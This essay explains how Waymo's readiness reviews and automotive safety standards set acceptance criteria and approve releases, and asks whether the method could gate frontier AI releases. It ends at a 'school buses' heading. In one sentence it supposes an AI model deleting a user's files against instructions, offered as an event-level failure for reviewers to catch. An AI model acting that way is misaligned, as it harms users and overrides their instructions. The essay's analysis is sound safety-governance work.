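# Automotive readiness reviews as a gate for frontier AI releases

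## What a readiness review decides

A readiness review formally assesses, at one point in time, whether a specific release of a system may go into use and under what conditions. Companies that build driverless cars hold such reviews because their software keeps changing, and a new version can drive worse than the old one in unforeseen ways. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its practice in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Waymo requires a new readiness determination for each software upgrade, major hardware change, move from supervised to driverless operation, or significant expansion of the places and conditions served. If it cannot establish readiness, it delays the step until it has dealt with the problems.

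A company could perhaps use a review of this kind to decide whether to release a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. Developers of these models also ship new versions often, on incomplete evidence, and someone has to approve or reject each one. But a driving system performs one task, and police and insurers have counted collisions, its most feared harm, for decades. The same AI model may write software for one user and answer questions about drug doses for the next, and people find uses for it that its developer had not listed. Whether the method carries over depends on exactly what the car companies are deciding, for which they have a fairly precise vocabulary.

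### Risk, and what remains of it

Most of the vocabulary comes from three standards. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as built but the specification is incomplete or the sensors are inadequate. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the autonomous vehicle as a whole system. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions in all three. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there can illustrate them.

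Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Phantom braking hurts nobody on an empty road, but in dense traffic the car behind may hit the braking car, and the risk depends on how often that happens and how bad the injuries are. Residual risk is what remains after the developer has applied all its safeguards. If engineers require two sensors to agree before the brakes engage, the residual risk comes from the false alarms that still get through. An acceptance criterion is a condition, stated in numbers or in words, for judging the residual risk acceptable, for example that phantom braking causes no more rear-end collisions per mile than human drivers do. A target is the level a release must reach on that criterion, such as a given number of test miles without a false alarm. The company sets the target before the evaluation.

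The operational design domain is the roads, places, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. If engineers designed the car for dry motorways, a clean record on those roads is weak evidence that it is safe in snow. Koopman and Widen add that a car with no human driver has to enforce this limit itself, including when a sudden storm puts it outside the domain mid-trip. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For phantom braking, it would connect the safety claim to the sensor design, simulations and road record, and explain why the test routes resemble the roads customers will drive on.

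### The social judgement in "unreasonable"

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can estimate how often phantom braking will injure someone, but they can't determine by measurement whether society should accept that injury rate or what benefit would justify it.

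For a long time the car industry could leave open the question of how much risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) notes that ISO 26262 contains no explicit acceptance criteria and instead prescribes measures that the industry knows from experience to be adequate. That worked for driver assistance, where a person could overrule the system and ordinary human driving served as the benchmark for accepted risk. Human driving no longer provides that benchmark once the driver is removed. The paper leaves the choice of criteria outside its framework and describes it as something for society to negotiate.

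The parties to that negotiation disagree widely about how safe a driverless car must be. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a report that popularised the idea of deploying driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. It also cites a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that a broadly acceptable goal would be a hundredfold improvement. The human driver used for comparison also needs a definition, since the fatality rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) reports that UN and European approval rules use a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle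 as the baseline. That baseline is defensible, but it is a judgment by regulators that no laboratory could have derived.

People inside the industry do not seem to have a private answer to what counts as "safe enough". Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). One of them, who builds structured safety arguments, said that "safe enough" at the top level remains hard to determine and may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement. None of the nine reported a generally effective solution. The sample is small, and the researchers found most of their interviewees through existing contacts. Still, Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) similarly acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should build its case for readiness.

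### From criterion to target

ISO 21448 separates the acceptance criterion from the validation target. The criterion sets how much risk is acceptable but not how to test for it. The target is specific to a particular test, which a system clearly passes or fails. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through the standard's own example, phantom braking by an automatic emergency braking system, in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

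The analyst first sets the criterion that the system must not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The analyst then calculates the highest acceptable rate, *A*, from traffic statistics by dividing the number of rear-end collisions in a year by the total distance driven that year. A safety factor can make this limit stricter.

To get from there to a target, the analyst assumes that false alarms occur independently and at a constant average rate. A system whose true rate is exactly *A* then has a probability of e^(−*A*τ) of driving a distance τ without a single one. To keep the chance of passing an unacceptable system at or below some small value α, the test distance has to be at least

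τ = −ln(α) / *A*

With α at 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the car must drive about three times the acceptable average distance between false alarms without producing a false alarm.

Rarer harms require much longer distances. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so the same formula would require roughly 222 million miles without a death. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways of reducing the required distance and found substantial gaps or weaknesses in all of them.

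The calculation also shows why engineers must set the target before the test. If a false alarm occurs before the end of the run, the system has failed. The engineers cannot keep driving until the average recovers, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad system above α. The result holds only if the test routes adequately cover the situations the car will meet in service, including those nobody has thought of. Likewise, a frontier model's score on a safety benchmark can serve as a target, but it supports a release decision only if somebody has written down which acceptance criterion it represents and why the test questions resemble what users will do.

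### A good average and a missed stop sign

Suppose a driverless car injures people less often per mile than human drivers do, but occasionally runs a stop sign. The car passes on an aggregate measure, which is a rate or average over many events, such as injury crashes per million miles. It still fails on an event-level measure, which is a judgement of how a system behaved in a single situation, regardless of its average record.

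Koopman and Widen extend the example to a case where pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death is caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They think the public might well refuse that trade-off. On the stipulated numbers, refusing would mean more deaths, but part of their reply is that nobody has those numbers at the start. Deaths per mile are so rare that the first years of service cannot establish the death rate, whereas people can see a car fail to stop. Also, every car in the fleet runs the same software, so one defect can cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws the update.

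American regulators already act on single behaviours. According to Koopman and Widen, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can require recalls, has not historically weighed a vehicle's net safety record against a specific defect. One recall concerned driving software programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. In November 2026 the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency is examining whether an earlier software recall worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

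Event-level tests also leave a gap, because a car can handle a thousand staged situations well without the results showing how often it will meet situations nobody staged. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) therefore argue for both kinds of criterion in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. Myers and Saigol (2020) turn the distinction into a scoring method in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. The car must always follow some rules, and a single violation fails the entire system. Other outcomes, such as leaving too small a safety margin, are acceptable if they are rare enough, which no single test can show. Traffic laws fall partly into each category, because a car may have to break one to avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause.

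*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) applies similar logic to AI agents, models that act through software tools. Its proposed release gate blocks a release if there is a critical safety failure or a breach of the limits on tool use, however good the overall score.

### What releasing a model can mean

A car company deploys a vehicle by putting it on public roads. An AI developer can release a model in several ways, and keeps a different amount of control in each.

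The developer may use the model only internally, for its own programming and research. The model may already be running code on the company's systems, so it can cause harm before any public release. The developer may give access to selected partners, whom it can vet, bind by contract and cut off individually. It may put the model into a public product, such as a chatbot, or offer it through a programming interface that other companies build on. Anyone who signs up can then use the model, but it still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a version. Finally, it may publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

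Waymo approves a specific configuration of its system for a specific use in specific places. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to approve one version of a model, with its safeguards, for one form of release. A decision about the model alone is incomplete because the same model might pass for release to twenty vetted partners but fail for release as a download.

### The four parts of the proposal

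Under the proposal, a developer would hold a readiness review before each such release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) includes all four parts of this review in its account of Waymo's readiness review.

The developer writes down its acceptance criteria and targets before it evaluates the release, so that it cannot choose them to fit the scores.

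The reviewers look at aggregate and event-level measures together. For an AI model, they could consider both the rate of harmful answers over a large sample of conversations and a single run in which the model deleted a user's files against instructions.

A readiness review needs a named body to accept the residual risk and answer for that decision. This follows from the definition of unreasonable risk, because if measurement cannot settle what is acceptable, people have to decide. At Waymo, an internal Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. This arrangement is open to objection even for cars, because ISO 26262 bases acceptability on society's moral concepts, but the board consists of company insiders.

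**Conditions attached to approval.** Favarò and colleagues describe approval as a decision about both whether and how to deploy. Waymo can narrow the operational design domain, release the software to the fleet in stages, cap the total mileage and divide it between cities. A cap limits exposure, meaning how much the system is used and so how often it could cause harm. A model developer could restrict the permitted uses, admit customers gradually or limit the number of tasks the model runs. It can enforce such limits only while it controls access to the model, and it loses that control if it publishes the weights.

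## Waymo's readiness review

The Safety Board decides at the end of an evaluation that Waymo has described over several years. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* set out the testing methods in 2020, when the company's cars had covered only 74,000 miles without a human driver. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues explained Waymo's argument that those methods are good enough. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, which Favarò and colleagues published in May 2025, describes the review itself. It lists twelve acceptance criteria and describes the roles of the people who propose targets, weigh the results and approve the release.

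The reviewers must predict how one configuration of the system will perform at a stated scale of deployment. They use tests of the new release and road data from earlier releases that resemble it. Of the twelve criteria, six are mainly about how the car would drive and six about whether Waymo's staff have looked for hazards, dealt with the ones they found and prepared for any they missed.

### How the car would drive

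Predicted collision risk comes closest to a direct estimate of harm. Reviewers estimate how many collisions of each severity the release would have per million miles and compare the result with a benchmark for human drivers.

The estimate comes from simulated deployments, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes two kinds. Engineers can replay recordings of earlier drives with the new software in control. This lets them test over many miles, but they have to model how the people in the recordings would have reacted to the new software's driving. Engineers can also have the new software drive a real car on public roads with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever the operator takes over, they simulate what would have happened otherwise and count any resulting collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) is a published example of this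 second method.

The human benchmark is partly a choice. Waymo rejected the ordinary driving test as too low a bar because it covers only basic skills in normal traffic. It also decided against using only drivers at their worst, such as drunk or distracted ones, because an automated car would beat them almost by definition. Instead, it uses crash and driving data to model a normal, safe driver and tailors the benchmark to the roads in question. The comparison is least certain for the most severe crashes, because there are few records of them and databases grade severity differently. The reviewers also consider how confident they can be in the comparison, whether the new release does worse than the last one, and how it handles particular kinds of encounter.

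Collision avoidance testing covers emergencies that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers put the car through thousands of these scenarios in simulation and compare it with a model of an attentive human driver. The modelled driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is sober, alert and already looking at the danger, which no real person manages all the time.

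Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) explains how the company models a driver's reaction time, starting from when events violate the driver's expectations. The modelled driver therefore reacts quickly when the car ahead brakes hard, and more slowly when a situation develops gradually. The driver can then brake, swerve left or swerve right, and according to Kusano and colleagues, the engineers count whichever response has the best outcome. A real driver would have to choose one without knowing the outcome.

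*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb where Waymo operates. The modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced serious injury risk by 84%, compared with 75% and 93% for Waymo's software. These results suggest that the benchmark is demanding, since an attentive driver would have prevented most of those crashes. They are weaker evidence about Waymo's cars, because Waymo built the model, chose the crashes and ran the simulations.

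Engineers sort the scenarios into groups by the type of conflict and the road users involved. To pass, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the modelled driver in each group, so good results against cars that cut in can't make up for poor results with pedestrians. The car doesn't have to beat the modelled driver in every scenario, which Kusano and colleagues consider impractical. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 5% between vehicles, 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, or 1.5% for child pedestrians. Waymo also gives the modelled driver faster reactions in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those groups harder to pass.

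Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the car met the criterion. They also repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies, to check that the simulation did not overstate the car's performance. But the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so the results cannot give a crash rate. The library was also incomplete. The engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions from supervised test drives, all in conflicts that another road user had started, and found that 106 had no counterpart in the library. They added the missing ones. Kusano and colleagues take this as a sign that the library already covered most conflicts, but a quarter seems a lot to miss for a library built systematically from crash records, driving data and an analysis of the local streets.

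For the rules-of-the-road criterion, engineers first have to turn traffic law into testable requirements. The release must then reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. For the rules Waymo prioritizes, reviewers also compare predicted performance with a target, either per mile or per encounter. The unit matters because a car meets a stopped school bus so rarely that it could illegally pass a sizable share of them and still have a low violation rate per mile. Reviewers also examine a sample of individual events, which may reveal a dangerous pattern that the rate doesn't show. Waymo has reasons beyond crashes to care about this criterion, since some of its methods count legal risk and people's perception of risk alongside physical harm, as Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023.

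The high-severity assessment concerns situations with a high potential for injury. Reviewers check whether the tests cover the reasonably foreseeable ones and how the release performs in them. They also look at how often engineers still discover new ones. A falling discovery rate suggests that few remain, but only in the conditions in which the cars have been driving. Where relevant, the assessment also covers dangers that the car itself creates, which collision avoidance testing leaves out.

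The criterion for vulnerable road users brings together evidence about pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders from all the other criteria. This part of the review is largely qualitative. Reviewers look for clusters of similar events that they might miss if each appeared in a different report.

Impeded progress covers the harm a car can do by not moving. Reviewers compare predicted rates with targets for improper stops, slow driving and strandings, where staff have to retrieve the car. They also consider stops near fast roads, delays to other traffic and collisions a badly placed car might contribute to. Engineers could reduce some collision risks by making the car stop whenever it is uncertain, but the release would then do badly on impeded progress.

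### Whether the staff have done their work

Favarò and colleagues give system safety, verification and validation, risk management, and field safety as examples of criteria that judge process. Cybersecurity and conservative severity estimates seem to belong with them, because in both cases reviewers judge how staff have handled known problems.

For system safety, analysts identify the ways the system could cause harm, including malfunctions, inadequate specifications and foreseeable misuse. Some of these hazards don't involve driving decisions, such as a blind spot left by sensor placement or an intruder getting into the car. For each cause, the analysts estimate the probability of harm and the worst plausible injury without any safeguards. If the risk exceeds its target, engineers must reduce it. The criterion depends on staff completing the analyses and verifying the resulting safety requirements.

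For verification and validation, every requirement has a measurable test. If a requirement has not passed its test, analysts assess the remaining risk. For cybersecurity, reviewers consider how hard each known weakness would be to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do.

Under the conservative severity estimates criterion, staff rate each bug they find on the road or in simulation by the worst outcome it could plausibly cause, even if the incident that revealed it was trivial. For example, a fault that made a car brake late and knock over a traffic cone might have killed a child in other circumstances. Staff meet the criterion when they have decided what to do about every bug within its scope.

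In Waymo's risk management process, any risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have applied their safeguards becomes an escalated issue with a deadline, and someone must review and approve it. The published criterion does not require every issue to be closed before release, so a release can apparently go ahead with known risks that Waymo has examined and accepted. This makes the quality of each decision to accept a risk important.

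Field safety covers problems that appear after the release. Staff collect reports from the cars, employees, passengers, suppliers and the public. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, engineers are on call at all hours and can take all or part of the fleet off the road. A committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams reviews this information and decides whether to act. A suspension can also cover only certain roads. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that Waymo stopped using Bay Area freeways in 2026 after its cars drove dangerously in construction zones, and prepared to return about two months later with updated software.

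Waymo includes field safety in its release criteria because its ability to react to problems affects how much risk it can responsibly take. According to the 2020 paper, Waymo can detect and correct problems sooner than a company that sells automated cars to the public, because it keeps direct control of its fleet. The reviewers therefore consider whether both the car and the monitoring programme work. Waymo also holds parallel reviews, outside the twelve criteria, of whether its operations and incident teams can support the release.

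### Weighing the results without a total

Waymo does not add the twelve results into a single risk figure. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative sum over such different sources of harm "is not currently achievable". They do not argue the point at length, but the results have no common unit: one criterion yields collisions per million miles, another the percentage of safety analyses that staff have completed, and another a judgement of how difficult an attack would be. The criteria also overlap. A near miss with a cyclist could count towards predicted collision risk, the high-severity assessment and the vulnerable-road-user review, so adding the results would count it several times.

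Favarò and colleagues also call the choice between aggregate and event-level measures a false one. An aggregate rate cannot replace judgements about individual events, because analysts may have extrapolated it from other data, in which case nobody can trace it to particular events to see what went wrong.

Even a simple count of collisions can mislead. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian scenarios. Engineers examined the individual cases and found that the older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. The release still met its criterion against the modelled driver, and Waymo accepted the change because it considered the new behaviour more cautious. That decision may well have been right, but it shows how much the result depends on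 the reviewers, who accepted more simulated collisions because they preferred the new style of driving.

None of the twelve criteria has formal priority, but some carry more weight in practice because their methods and data are more mature. A new measure usually enters the review for information only and becomes a formal criterion later if it proves useful. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk. They add in a footnote that a single event can still block a whole deployment or restrict one already under way, and that both have happened, though they don't identify the events.

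This leaves some doubt about what happens when a target is missed. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues wrote that failure to meet a target delays approval and triggers immediate engineering work. The 2025 account puts more emphasis on judging all the evidence together. The two are compatible if a missed target always prompts an investigation but does not always prevent approval. In that case, the targets are less strict than the pass-or-fail validation target in ISO 21448. Neither paper states whether the Safety Board has ever approved a release that missed a target.

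Other companies seem to work similarly. The testing experts Song and colleagues interviewed combined requirements, accumulated mileage, benchmarks and engineering judgement, and none relied on a universal acceptance criterion.

### Who sets the targets and who approves

Three tiers of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, a technical expert who runs it and recommends its targets. During a review, the owner writes a report on the release and presents it to the more senior tiers. The Steering Committee consists of senior leaders from technical and management functions. It turns the owners' proposals into guidance on targets for each planned release, and later drafts a recommendation on whether to approve the release. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, can change the proposed targets and makes the final decision on both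 the targets and the approval.

Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle, but the owners, who know the most about a test, may already have a good idea of what the software will score. The two senior tiers can correct a target that looks too easy, but they depend on the owners to explain what would be reasonable. Senior leaders can question the technical experts without going through the committee's summary.

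A separate team writes the safety case to document and pressure-test the methods behind the review, according to Waymo. The team examines whether the review can be trusted, and the Safety Board decides on the release. For every criterion, the team has to argue that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence of meeting it. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, which is a known weakness of safety cases. In response, Waymo added two columns to its template, which Favarò and colleagues described in 2023. The team must state the limits of each argument in one column, and describe alternatives and explain why it rejected them in the other.

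The team's leaders are certified safety experts who did not develop or practise the methods. The owners check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues caution that the quality of the argument does not show whether the driving system is good.

### Conditions on an approval

The Safety Board can limit a release's driving conditions, pace of rollout and total mileage, and can divide that mileage among cities. The division matters because the same approval can carry different risks in different places. Favarò and colleagues give the example of rain, which may be within the approved range in two cities but differ in amount and predictability.

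A mileage cap limits the damage from a bad prediction. Suppose reviewers predict one serious crash per 10 million miles, and the board allows 1 million miles. The expected number of serious crashes is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, under the same assumptions as the test-distance formula. If the true rate is five times as high, the expected number rises to 0.5 and the chance of at least one rises to about 39%.

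But in that second case, the fleet still has a 61% chance of completing its million miles without a serious crash, in which case the staff learn little about their mistake. A small deployment protects the public partly by producing few serious events, which also means little direct evidence about them. That is one reason to watch for milder and more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking, during the rollout.

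### A hypothetical release for denser fog

Favarò and colleagues mention denser fog as a new capability that the board could include in a release or leave out. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the company's cars already drive in fog. Suppose Waymo wants to carry passengers in thicker fog, with visibility down to 80 metres, in San Francisco and San Diego. The details below are hypothetical, but the criteria and decision-makers are Waymo's.

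Engineers first define the release: the software, the vehicle, the range of visibility, the two cities and the number of miles. The owners then propose targets. For collision avoidance testing, the owner has to decide how far the modelled human driver can see. The standard may be impossible to meet if the modelled driver can see through the fog, and it will be too low if that driver goes too fast for the visibility. The Steering Committee prepares guidance on this and the other targets, and the Safety Board approves that guidance before anyone sees the results.

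For system safety, analysts consider how the water droplets in fog affect the cameras and the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers require the car to recognise when the fog is too thick and find a safe place to stop. They add a test for this requirement under verification and validation. If the cars receive visibility readings over a network, the cybersecurity team considers what an attacker could do by falsifying them.

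The engineers repeat the collision avoidance scenarios with simulated fog, as Kusano and colleagues report doing for light fog in the San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation. The engineers also add new scenarios, such as an unlit car standing in the lane. To estimate predicted collision risk, they send test cars with trained operators out in real fog. Recordings from clear days are less useful because people drive differently in fog. Foggy miles are also scarce, so the estimate has a wide margin of error.

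Suppose the release meets its collision targets and stops at every stop sign in the tests of road rules. But it misses its target for impeded progress because the cars stop in their lane when they meet fog. The high-severity reviewers are also unhappy because engineers are still finding a new dangerous scenario almost every week. In one, the car brakes too late for a cyclist without lights.

Staff log the late braking as a bug and rate it as potentially fatal, even though the cyclist existed only in a simulation. Somebody in the vulnerable-road-user review notices two milder cases from other tests that look similar. Risk management escalates the issue and gives the engineers a deadline. The field safety team shows it can quickly withdraw cars from a foggy district, and the operations team works out how to reach stranded passengers.

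After the owners present their reports, the committee could recommend rejection because of the cyclist alone, whatever the average collision rate. Suppose instead that the engineers revise the software and test the new candidate. Both faults disappear, but only when visibility is above 150 metres. The committee recommends a narrower release. The board agrees and allows driving in fog only when visibility is at least 150 metres. It starts with a few cars and caps their mileage. It also limits the release to San Francisco, where the test cars have driven in the most fog, and postpones the San Diego release.

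The safety-case team examines the argument that simulated fog is a fair substitute for real fog and records the argument's weaknesses. After the launch, staff compare the actual rates of hard braking and improper stops with the predicted rates. If the cars do worse than expected, the on-call engineers can stop them from driving in fog without suspending the whole service.

### What the published account leaves open

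Waymo has not published the targets behind its twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks after discussing more precisely which measures to use. Other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of its targets, and the collision avoidance paper does so in detail. But an outsider can usually see only what kind of test a release must pass, not how hard the test is. Another company could adopt all twelve criteria, follow every step and still approve dangerous cars if its targets were lenient.

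Like the members of the Safety Board, the safety-case team and its additional reviewer work for Waymo. They may all be competent and sincere, but their employer gains from an approval and loses time and money from a delay. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes Waymo's announcement that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme against industry standards and best practices. The audit is useful, but it doesn't give TÜV SÜD a vote on each release. State regulators have more direct power. California's utilities commission approved a large expansion of the service in August 2026, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026). In November, the state's motor vehicle department ordered the cars off freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent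 hazard'* (2026).

The paper states that its criteria are not sufficient to establish the absence of unreasonable risk. A company also needs the staff, tools and management practices to apply them, and the paper advises caution to anyone who copies the list without these. The paper was written entirely by Waymo employees and contains no record of an actual review. It is good evidence of how the company intends to make decisions, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when a launch date is close and a result is disappointing.

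The method also assumes, as Favarò and colleagues stated in 2023, that engineers can draw up a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards. The gaps that engineers found in the collision avoidance library suggest that this is difficult even for driving.

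## Waymo and Cruise on the road after approval

When Waymo's Safety Board approves a release, it relies on a prediction of how the cars will drive. Waymo has not published those predictions, so nobody outside the company can compare them with the results. Outsiders can only check whether the approved cars crashed less than human drivers, and whether they did anything a review should have caught. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, lost its California permits after one crash in San Francisco in October 2023, largely because of what its staff did afterwards.

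### Fewer crashes than human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Waymo researchers wrote the paper, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For the human benchmark, they used police crash records and state estimates of distance driven, limited to passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo used.

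Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so the researchers weighted the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these are missing from police records. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the human mileage total includes both vehicles when two human drivers collide. Counting that collision once would roughly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

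In its summary of the results, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports an 85% reduction for serious injuries. All these figures include crashes that somebody else caused.

Waymo now updates the comparison on a public dashboard and lets anyone download the data. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas.

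| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 95% reduction in the top row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The exact method Waymo uses to calculate 95% confidence intervals for counts gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for three crashes, so the true reduction could be about 85% to 99%. Crashes causing any injury were more numerous, at about 183 against an expected 1,024, so the range for that reduction is narrower, from 79% to 85%.

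These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the data. When Waymo can't obtain the police report on a crash, it marks the crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury category. That category has a total of only three crashes, so each missing report could change the rate substantially. The reported reductions also depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco (0.56 and 0.67), but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo can report a reduction of 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco.

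The human drivers in this comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo cannot use its model of an attentive driver here, because nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers drive.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, and its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections. It also cites Waymo's earlier study of 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes, a figure that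 has barely changed as the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same streets. That evidence is less informative about the reviews, because the totals pool many software releases and a bad one could go unnoticed. Waymo uses the review before release to decide what is "safe enough" and treats the crash figures as a later check on that process.

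### How many miles a rare event needs

Under the test-distance formula for phantom braking, a car must drive about 3/*A* miles without an event to rule out a rate of *A* per mile with 95% confidence. The same formula applies to any event that a fleet has not yet recorded, so after *n* miles without the event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n* per mile. If the true rate were higher, the chance of driving that far without the event would have been less than 5%.

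The rule of three is a useful check on Waymo's dashboard, which shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, the cars had driven 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound on their rate of such crashes is about 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Cars somewhat worse than human drivers could therefore have had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta over that distance.

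Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, since it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars must drive to show that they are better than people when they do sometimes kill someone. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* the cars' true rate, the distance for 95% confidence is approximately

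*n* = *λ* × (1.645 / (*H* − *λ*))²

If self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths.

The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so large improvements are much easier to demonstrate than small ones. Injuries are also far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles are enough for the same 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement in reported injuries. Waymo can be confident about injuries because its improvement is much larger than that.

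Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and it acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crash rates. Even if nobody had died in its 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

A single release is driven far too few miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the national rate. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. A release that stays on the road for eight weeks would therefore cover about 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the national rate.

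*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if engineers knew nothing about it except its mileage. Its author prefers to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. This question seems more realistic, since no company releases a car without other evidence. But the author concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it. The judgement about the rarest and worst outcomes therefore rests mostly on the review, and driving on the road can do little to correct it.

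### The school buses

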